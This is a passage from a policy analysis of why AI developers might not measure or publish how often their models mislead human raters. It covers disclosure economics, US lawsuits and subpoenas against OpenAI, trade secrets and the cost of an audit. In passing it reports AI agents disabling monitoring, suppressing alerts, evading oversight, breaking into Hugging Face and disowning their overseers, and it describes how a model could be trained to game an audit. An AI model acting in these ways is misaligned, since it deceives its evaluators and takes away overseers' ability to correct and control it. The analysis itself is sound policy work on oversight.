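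A secret test therefore gives a firm a chance of good publicity and, apart from the cost, leaves it no worse off if the news is bad. The result may also help it improve the product, which the example ignores. Golding finds that when testing is costly, firms never test too little and may test too much. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. A firm that must publish whatever it finds can no longer hide a bad result, so anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to deal with the risk that it will discourage testing. For example, Dranove and Jin suggest that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose them all.

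The risk of a leak isn't enough to make a firm worse off on average for testing. Even if a leak were certain, buyers would learn the firm's true quality, which averages 0.5 across all possible results, and an untested firm never receives more than 0.5. Testing leaves the firm worse off on average only if being caught with a bad result hurts it more than the result itself, for instance because customers resent the concealment or a court holds the firm liable for what it knew.

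A developer could usually run an evaluator-deception audit without anyone outside noticing, because it has its own raters and already collects their judgments. If it instead hired well-known outside evaluators, customers would learn that a result existed and would read silence as bad news. A company that already suspected a high rate might then prefer not to test at all.

Concern for reputation better explains why a developer would measure the rate and keep it private than why it would not measure it at all. The difference matters to a regulator because an order to hand over existing results will produce nothing if the company has never measured the rate.

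The same theory predicts that some firms will publish. The threshold never rises above 0.5, so at least half of the firms that test should have a result worth announcing. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both measured the rate, and their results were independent, the chance that both would stay silent would be at most one in four. For five developers, it would be at most about 3%. Silence from two companies is therefore weak evidence that something besides reputation is keeping them from publishing, while silence across the whole industry would be stronger. The results may not be independent, however, because developers train their models in similar ways.

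### What publication costs, and whom

Even a firm with a good result may lose more than it gains by publishing it. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that includes both a fixed cost of disclosure and uncertainty about which firms have tested. The cost can include the work of making a figure credible and the reactions of regulators, consumers or competitors. In the worked example with p = 0.5, a cost of 0.1 raises the disclosure threshold from 0.41 to 0.52, so slightly more than half of the tested firms stay silent. With the same cost, firms with results below 0.2 would stay silent even if buyers knew that every firm had tested.

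Disclosure also costs some real firms more than others, and outsiders can't observe the difference. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted a version of their theory to companies' earnings forecasts. The forecasts included a substantial number of negative surprises, which the classic theories rule out, and the estimated disclosure costs were high on average but varied widely. A company with low costs may therefore volunteer bad news. That could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic already publish unflattering results, but not what would make a false approval rate more costly to publish.

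The evidence that Dranove and Jin review, mostly from outside technology, suggests that customers do react to bad figures, but often weakly. Before US law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing did not disclose the fat content, and the fattiest of these dressings lost significant sales once the labels appeared. Hospitals whose scores fell two standard deviations below expectations stood to lose about $1.4 million a year in revenue. But when the US government published ratings of health plans for its retired employees, only 0.7% of them changed their choice of plan because of the ratings.

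People respond most when a rating differs from what they already believed. Many users already know that chatbots make mistakes, so they might not react much to a false approval rate of 45%. But they might be alarmed to learn that trained raters miss so many of the errors.

The company may not know how people would react to the rate if it were published. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) makes the case for silence when a firm is unsure of its audience's preferences. A bank that uses an AI model to check contracts presumably wants errors that are easy to spot. Someone who chats with the model for companionship may care more about its manner, and many users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

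### A number with nothing beside it

The theory also assumes that buyers can tell a good result from a bad one. They mostly can't do this with a false approval rate, because it depends so much on the questions and the raters. A developer that tested its model on difficult legal questions could easily report a higher rate than a rival that used school arithmetic, even if its own model was less misleading.

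Hospitals have faced this problem for decades. Dranove and Jin point out that simple death rates make large teaching hospitals look worse than they are, because these hospitals admit sicker patients. Statisticians can adjust for the patients' condition, but one researcher got markedly different rankings from the same data by changing the adjustment. Some consumers allow for such differences. After report cards on fertility clinics appeared, clinics that had high birth rates because they treated many young patients had lower market shares. A developer that published its questions, its raters' qualifications and the time they had would give readers a better chance of making similar allowances.

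*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) concludes that, in a market like Dye's, more noise in how a figure is interpreted lowers the threshold for disclosure, so firms disclose more often, not less. One plausible reason is that an unclear bad result does less damage than a clear one. This assumes readers know the figure is noisy and discount it accordingly. A headline that a company's AI "fools its own testers 45% of the time" would reach many people who don't know to discount it.

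The difficulty is worst for the company that publishes first. Unravelling requires buyers to know how quality varies across the market. Without another developer's figure, they cannot tell whether 45% is among the best rates or the worst, so the company could look bad even if it has the best AI model in the industry. The experts in *EduPanel* were doing a different task, so the fact that they missed more than half of the planted errors does not show that 45% is a good rate. In terms of the worked example, the first publisher knows its rate but not its place between 0 and 1.

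The figure could also lower people's opinion of all chatbots. Dranove and Jin say every cigarette manufacturer was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking for the same reason, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. The first AI developer to publish would get most of the press coverage, while its rivals would see how customers reacted before deciding whether to publish. People would also expect the developer to publish again. Dranove and Jin describe a theory in which a seller withholds a good score because it fears having to disclose a worse one later.

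A developer could reduce these problems by publishing something less informative than the rate. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that when sellers choose the test, pass/fail certification is likely to dominate. An AI company might announce that its model had met an internal standard for not misleading raters, without disclosing the rate or how demanding the standard was. It could also report only that a new model had a lower rate than the last one, as developers already do for other failures. Readers couldn't tell from either announcement whether RLHF had raised the rate.

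### Whether candour earns trust

However, a company might gain from being known for publishing its bad results. Customers would then believe its good results, and believe it when it said it had not run a test.

Golding doubts that this would lead to full disclosure. The worked example shows why. At p = 0.5, a firm that always publishes loses an average of 0.043 by revealing results that others would hide. In return, customers who trust it value it at 0.5 instead of 0.41 whenever it truthfully says that it has not tested. Since that happens half the time, the average gain is also 0.043. The gain and the loss cancel out exactly, even before counting the years it may take to earn that trust. Once the firm has a good reputation, it is tempted to hide a bad result and say that it has not tested. Customers can catch it only slowly, by noticing that it says this too often or that the products it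 calls untested are worse than average.

Golding shows that firms disclose more when buyers are more risk-averse, because those buyers pay less for a product of unknown quality. A hospital or law firm choosing an AI model might well be risk-averse. The example also leaves out any wider benefit of disclosure, such as regulators or employees trusting the company more on other matters.

Evidence on whether companies benefit from candour is mostly indirect. Dranove and Jin report that companies in industries that depend heavily on outside finance disclosed more financial information, and that fuller disclosure lowered their cost of borrowing and of raising equity. AI developers also need a great deal of capital, so they might benefit in the same way, although an embarrassing safety figure is different from financial information. The review also covers voluntary accreditation. Parents choosing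 a childcare centre took accreditation into account, but less so for long-established centres, which suggests that candour might help a new AI company more than it would help OpenAI. Websites carrying a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified online trustworthiness, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, apparently because TRUSTe did little checking. Customers would likewise have good reason to ignore an AI developer's figures if nobody could verify them.

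None of these cases involves a company volunteering a bad safety result and then gaining or losing customers. The closest AI example is OpenAI's disclosure that Astra had attempted to evade oversight, but The Next Web's mixed reaction is weak evidence of what customers did.

Developers could avoid the risk of going first by publishing together. Dranove and Jin note that firms sometimes disclose quality jointly when buyers' mistrust threatens the whole market. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models once, in August 2025. If they measured false approval rates on the same questions with the same raters, readers could compare the two companies' figures. The company with the higher rate would have little reason to agree to publication once it knew the result, so both would have to commit to publishing before either had seen the numbers.

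## Lawsuits and investigations: a reason not to measure, and a way to obtain what was measured

In economists' models of disclosure, a secret test leaves a firm worse off on average only if being caught with a bad result harms it more than the result itself. US law can create this extra harm. A company that kept selling a product it knew was dangerous usually faces heavier liability than one that did not know, and its opponents can often obtain the records that show what it knew.

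### How an internal rate could become evidence

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. The federal rules allow requests for anything relevant that is not legally privileged, including unpublished test results and emails about them, as long as the burden of producing it is proportionate to the case. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can also use investigative subpoenas to demand documents before they sue.

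Suppose the example developer has an audit on file showing that its false approval rate rose from 30% to 45% after RLHF. A man then takes too much of a medicine on the chatbot's advice and sues. Manufacturers generally have a duty to warn of dangers they know or should know about, although courts are still working out how far product law applies to chatbots. The audit would help him prove that the company knew its model's errors had become harder to spot, but not that this change caused his injury, since the raters were other people judging other answers. Private plaintiffs already bring such claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

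States also have laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, and the *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI relies on one. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Florida also argues that ChatGPT's harms are unfair, partly because consumers could not reasonably have avoided them.

A false approval rate bears directly on both points. AI companies commonly tell users that a chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important answers, but checking helps only if people can find the mistakes. If raters paid to check still approve 45% of wrong answers, a state could argue that ordinary users had no reasonable way to protect themselves. A hallucination rate would support that argument less well because it measures how often the model makes errors, not whether anyone catches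 them. This may be one reason a developer would publish other unflattering figures but not its false approval rate.

What a company knew can also increase what it has to pay. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. For a product with millions of users, the total would depend heavily on what the court counted as one violation.

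In private suits, a defendant that knew of a danger can be made to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant rather than to compensate the victim. In California, a plaintiff has to show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company's own tests can supply that evidence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. The jury had heard that Ford's crash tests revealed the tank's weakness and that its managers went ahead with production anyway.

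A company preparing to sell shares to the public must also consider investors. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a public offering in June. The registration statement for such an offering must not contain a material falsehood or omit a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

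That doesn't require a company to publish every test. But if the example developer had already measured a rate of 45% and told investors that its model "may" make errors that people fail to notice, investors could later argue that it had presented a known problem as a mere possibility. In a claim over the registration statement, they would not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

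### Why not testing is also a risk

A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to run the audit. But courts often ask what a company should have known, as well as what it did know. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their products and said they had a duty to test those products.

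An AI developer would now find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Wen and colleagues posted their experiment in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI explained how a signal based on users' approval had probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The developer could still argue that it was not reasonable to expect an evaluator-deception audit. It could say that the audit is not standard practice, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a false approval rate. It could also cite the critique by Chandna and colleagues to argue that the 2024 experiment did not reflect normal training.

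A plaintiff may also have to show what the missing test would have found. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a California appeal court refused to recognise an independent duty to run long-term tests on breast implants, because the link to the plaintiff's injury would have depended on the results of tests that nobody had done. This is less of a problem with an AI model, because an expert can run the missing audit years later if the company has kept the versions from before and after training.

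### How far privilege protects an audit

Companies sometimes run sensitive investigations through their lawyers to keep them out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about what a 45% rate means for the company's liability would probably be privileged. The raters' verdicts and the gold labels probably would not be, especially if the company collected them for training or testing.

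A separate rule protects work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Capital One tried to use this rule to withhold a report on its 2019 data breach, which its lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway. An audit that a developer repeats for each model, or uses to decide whether to release one, has an equally clear business purpose.

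Some companies have asked courts to recognize a privilege that protects honest self-criticism from disclosure. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to extend that privilege to routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of other incentives to carry them out.

Keeping the result secret also makes it harder to use. Engineers need the figure to repair the model, but the company's claim to privilege weakens as it circulates the figure more widely for ordinary business. If the company shows the audit to outside evaluators, or quotes it in public to defend itself, it may lose the privilege altogether.

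### When testing pays

An example with invented amounts shows how these risks combine. A developer suspects that its model misleads raters and estimates its expected liability, which is the cost of possible lawsuits weighted by their probability. The audit itself costs $1 million.

| What the company does | Expected liability |
|---|---|
| Does not test | $10 million |
| Tests, and fixes the fault | $7 million, including the repair |
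| Tests, and leaves the fault unfixed | $60 million |

An unfixed fault harms users equally whether or not the company has tested for it, but the company's liability is six times higher after a test because it knew about the fault.

Let q be the probability that the company can fix the fault. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of testing is:

1 + 7q + 60(1 − q) = 61 − 53q

Testing saves money if this is less than $10 million, so q has to be above 51/53, or about 96%. At 90%, the expected cost with testing would still be $13.3 million. Wen and colleagues prevented most of the rise in false approval by training on gold labels, so the fault may well be fixable, but few engineers would promise a 96% chance of success before seeing the audit.

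If the repair fails, the company could also withhold the model and lose the profit, or release it with a specific warning, which would drive away some customers but reduce its liability. If the cheapest alternative costs c million dollars, testing pays when q is above (c − 9)/(c − 7).

| If the company cannot fix the fault, it | Cost (c) | Testing pays if the chance of a fix is above |
|---|---|---|
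| Sells the model and says nothing | $60 million | 96% |
| Withholds the model | $20 million | 85% |
| Warns users | $12 million | 60% |

If an alternative costs less than $9 million, testing is financially worthwhile regardless of the chance of a repair. Withholding a flagship model could easily cost more than the $60 million in liability, so it would not help. Undoing an update is usually cheaper, and OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o within about a day.

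The example assumes that the audit is certain to find a fault. If it instead had a 50% chance of finding none, and expected liability after a clean result were $1 million, the original threshold would drop from 96% to 81%.

The result depends even more on how courts treat ignorance. If they considered failure to test negligent, and this raised the company's expected liability without a test to $30 million, the audit would pay only if the chance of a repair were above about 58%. If they treated the company as knowing everything a reasonable test would have shown, not testing might also cost $60 million, and the audit would pay with as little as a 2% chance of a repair.

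Fear of liability can therefore explain why a developer would decide not to measure at all, which concern for reputation explains poorly. But this explanation applies only to a company that expects a bad result, doubts that it can fix the problem, cannot cheaply withdraw the model or warn users, and believes that courts will excuse its ignorance. A developer that reasoned this way would be unlikely to announce it, so the example shows only that the motive is plausible.

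### The attorneys general's letter

Forty-two attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, on 9 December 2025. The state attorneys general (2025) were worried about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, and linked such chatbots to several deaths. They define sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and write that a model may seek that approval by tailoring its answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators, rather than actually improving the responses". An evaluator-deception audit measures very similar behavior.

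They also blame the training method. They argue that relying too heavily on RLHF can make a model sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend, and they cite research by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update. They warn that the companies might be breaking laws on warning users, defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

The letter contains 16 demands. The attorneys general want the companies to train everyone who provides RLHF ratings in company policies on sycophantic and "delusional" outputs. "Delusional" covers any output that is false or likely to mislead the user. The companies should also test models for such outputs and publish the results before release. They should accept outside audits that state and federal regulators can review, and let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings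 without the company's approval. The attorneys general also want protection for employees and contractors who raise concerns about sycophancy, which could matter to raters who notice that they are approving bad answers.

A company could do all this without calculating a false approval rate. It could publish ordinary sycophancy test results instead. Training the raters might make them harder to mislead, but the company would not know by how much unless it compared their verdicts with gold labels.

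The attorneys general asked each of the 13 companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. Their letter created no new legal duty, but it put the companies on notice. If a court later has to decide what one of them should have known about RLHF, the letter will be obvious evidence.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. Lyn, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the coalition asked for documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models and "model sycophancy". If OpenAI has ever calculated a false approval rate, that request might well cover it. The company said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively with their offices.

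Other investigations concern the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena about the company's safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served another about "cybersecurity incidents and risks" (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it is also conducting an industry-wide probe that includes Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

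By mid-November, 11 states had sued OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists six of them as signers of the December letter, but not California or Texas. No court has yet found that the states' allegations are true.

Florida was the first to sue, filing against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. To show that they knew of ChatGPT's dangers, the state quotes OpenAI's own publications. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. In its post on sycophancy, it admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

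Florida's allegations about poor testing come mostly from former employees and the press. The state says that OpenAI moved up the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed, and launched it after Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Based on these claims, the Florida Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI was negligent because it did not test adequately, and that it deceived consumers by implying that it had. The office also objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

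Florida had to rely on outsiders' figures for sycophancy. The *Washington Post* analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs of one user who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that the chatbot had agreed with the user in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Neither analysis measured how often people accept a false answer.

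The state also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking regardless of the truth. OpenAI has described the GPT-4o problem as unintended. An internal audit could show whether the company knew that training was making errors harder to catch, but not why it trained the model that way.

The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* quotes OpenAI's response that it was "committed to getting this right". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* records that Florida asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues.

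Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They also allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages users to trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Arizona's attorney general wrote that "a trained tendency toward agreement" overwhelms the safety guardrails, in a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

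Kansas based part of its case on OpenAI's incident reports. Its attorney general told the court that AI agents had written themselves instructions stating that they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". OpenAI had disclosed such instructions weeks earlier, among the six incidents it published with its new reporting framework.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, acknowledged that no system is perfect, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The states' allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

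**Texas** sued OpenAI on 23 October. On accuracy, the state objects to a lack of disclosure. Its press release, published as The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), says that language models can produce inaccurate or harmful information "without this risk being disclosed to users". OpenAI said it had worked closely with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* adds that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 and measurably reduced inappropriate responses in sensitive conversations.

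**California** sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Bonta alleges that the company made misleading statements about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. He seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

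Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites both publications.

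He also relies on what OpenAI has not disclosed, saying that its "lack of transparency" makes it impossible to know the full extent of its violations. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material, "self-serving blog posts" and some redacted correspondence with outsiders, as The Vanguard USA reports from CyberScoop's account of the complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office is still waiting for answers to "detailed questions" about the incidents.

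OpenAI disputes this account. When California served its subpoena, the company told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). After the suit, Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

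These cases give a company's lawyers reasons to fear both publishing results and staying silent. Florida, Kansas and California all quote or draw on OpenAI's own admissions, which the company can hardly deny. Plaintiffs would probably cite a published false approval rate in the next complaint. But Texas and California also attack OpenAI for what it left out, and its published reports are now its best evidence of good faith. OpenAI has also raised expectations by promising more tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares the company's public statements about sycophancy with its actions, partly to help enforcers.

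### What investigators can obtain

A subpoena for documents covers only records that exist. If OpenAI has never measured its false approval rate, it can answer New York's request in full without providing a figure. Investigators might still be able to calculate the rate if the company has raters' verdicts and gold labels from before and after training, since the state could demand those records and have its own expert analyze them. An investigator who asks only for documents about "sycophancy" may never receive them, because the company could have stored them as ordinary training data.

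Lawsuits give states more options. Once a company expects a suit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them. In federal and California courts, a party can ask to test or sample the other side's material as well as read it. A state could therefore ask for access to two versions of a model and hire its own raters to judge their answers. The judge would have to weigh the burden on the company and the risk to its trade secrets, and might refuse. If the judge agreed, the state would run and pay for the audit itself.

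The FTC can also order companies to file special reports that answer specific questions. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could use a similar order to ask a developer whether it compares raters' verdicts with gold labels and what it has found. It is much less clear that the FTC could use such an order to make a company recruit raters and run a new experiment.

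All of this takes time. California served its subpoena at the end of September and was complaining about the answers by mid-November. A company can object that a request is too broad or that the documents are privileged, and the state then has to negotiate or ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Even a complete answer may not reach the public, because investigators often have to keep what they receive confidential, and courts can seal trade secrets. So a successful subpoena works like a one-off duty to report to a regulator, with no duty to publish.

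A state generally needs a judgment or a settlement to get a new measurement from an unwilling company. Texas is seeking a judgment that could lead to such a measurement. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the model's safety. The evaluator could require a false approval rate before signing off, but could also accept the tests OpenAI already runs, unless the order listed the required measurements.

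Settlements can change how a company operates without a ruling on whether it broke the law. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement. The states suing OpenAI could require, as a condition of settling, an audit of how often its models mislead human evaluators. They could also require the company to publish the result.

Such a condition would bind only OpenAI, not Anthropic, Google or the other developers, so OpenAI would be the only company with an embarrassing figure to explain. OpenAI spokesman Jason Deutrom made a similar objection to the Texas suit, saying the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*).

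## Trade secrets and the cost of an audit

A law that made every developer measure its false approval rate would answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. Developers could still object that an audit would expose their trade secrets or cost too much.

### What a rival could learn

US law protects business information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. An audit of how often a model misleads human evaluators could draw on five kinds of material that a developer might want to protect.

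| Material | Use to the auditor | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from before and after RLHF | Comparing the two versions' false approval rates | What the later training adds, with examples to imitate |
| Instructions to raters | Reproducing the raters' working conditions | What the developer counts as a good answer |
| Raters' verdicts | Calculating the rate without hiring new raters | Data for training a reward model |
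| Reward-model scores | Checking whether training rewarded the errors that raters missed | The developer's preferences, in a form that can guide training |
| Mix of training tasks | Choosing questions like those used in training | Which skills the developer is paying to improve |

Developers take leaks of this kind seriously. In March 2026, hackers breached Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training data for AI companies. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed clients' labelling protocols, criteria for selecting data and training strategies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated the breach but did not pause its projects.

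Rivals also want a model's outputs and its judgments of other outputs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of the three, DeepSeek, used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model does. An auditor's verdicts and scores would be useful to a rival for the same purpose.

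However, the audit's sample of outputs would be small. An audit of 9,000 answers would equal 6% of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, and less than 0.1% of the 13 million it attributes to MiniMax. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes even DeepSeek's total as quite small for training a language model. Any customer can already collect answers from a released model, so only the earlier version's answers would be new to a rival. The instructions to raters are more sensitive, because one leaked copy would reveal them in full.

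An auditor needs only some of the five kinds of material to calculate the rate: answers from both versions, gold labels, and enough of the instructions to put raters in realistic conditions. Reward-model scores help explain a high rate but aren't used to calculate it, so an auditor could ask for them only if the rate turned out to be worrying.

### Letting an auditor in

In a report on its members' approach to third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need and that developers should protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a 2025 paper, warns that wider access to weights or training pipelines could create risks of catastrophic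 misuse. An audit of how often a model misleads human evaluators can address both concerns because the auditor needs the model's answers but not its weights.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, each with deeper access than the last:

| Level | Typical access | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, and limited non-public information | Weeks to a few months |
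| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, internal documents and staff interviews | Months |
| AAL-3 | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Several years |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Ongoing |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and the top two levels not yet feasible. AAL-1 would provide most of what an evaluator-deception audit needs, but the auditor would have to trust the company's description of each model version. A developer could supply a "before" version that had already been through part of RLHF, which would probably make the rise in deception look smaller. An AAL-2 auditor could compare that version with samples of the training logs, although Brundage and colleagues warn that sophisticated fraud could go undetected at this level too.

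Auditors can keep what they see confidential by signing nondisclosure agreements, using monitored devices or working on the company's premises. Companies already use "clean rooms" to share sensitive information during mergers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the research organisation METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report.

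Those terms would let a developer keep its rater instructions secret without letting it rewrite the auditor's conclusions. But an unpublished false approval rate is also non-public evidence, so the developer could use the same veto to suppress it. To prevent this, the contract would have to exclude the rate from the veto before the audit began.

Another form of protection is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs tests in one, so the developer doesn't have to hand over its weights and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the test. The tests cost 21.7 times as much as on ordinary graphics processors, the chips that usually run AI models. Even so, if an answer normally cost 10 cents to generate, generating 9,000 answers in an enclave would cost less than $20,000. Model size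 is a bigger obstacle, because running large models entirely inside such hardware is impractical, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). An enclave also can't hide the answers from the human raters who have to judge them.

### Publishing the rate but not the test

The case for secrecy is much weaker once the audit is over. To interpret the rate, readers need to know the broad subject areas, the number of answers, the raters' qualifications and time limit, and how the auditor obtained gold labels. None of this would tell a rival how to train a better model. Publishing a separate rate after every change to training might reveal which changes worked, but publishing one rate from before RLHF and one from after would not.

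Companies have nevertheless made broad claims about secrecy. In a post on the EU's code of practice for AI, Google wrote that requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage model development in Europe. xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that datasets and their uses are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

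In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). Hattingh, a legal commentator, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. Those summaries reveal something about what goes into a model, whereas a false approval rate describes only how people respond to its answers. If xAI's argument fails for the summaries, it would be even harder to make for the rate.

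xAI has a second argument that does not depend on secrecy. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company also objects under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A developer could raise the same objection to publishing a rate, however little the rate revealed about its methods.

Publishing the test questions would let developers train on them. A model that memorised the right answers would make fewer errors on the test, but raters would not necessarily approve a smaller share of the errors that remained. A developer could also train the model to sound doubtful on those questions, so that raters would reject more of its wrong answers. This would lower the share of wrong answers that raters approve on the test without any improvement in ordinary use.

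The auditor can keep most of the questions secret and publish only a few examples. This is hard because the developer can see questions sent to a model on its servers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) suggests using enclaves to hide the questions. OpenMined has tested its software for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

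A simpler safeguard is to have the developer hand over fixed copies of both versions before it sees any questions, and to write new questions for the next audit. New questions would add little to the cost, because experts have to check each new model's answers anyway, unless a computer can mark them.

### The price of 900 wrong answers

Suppose an auditor expects a false approval rate of about 30% and wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of wrong answers that raters must judge is:

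0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 896

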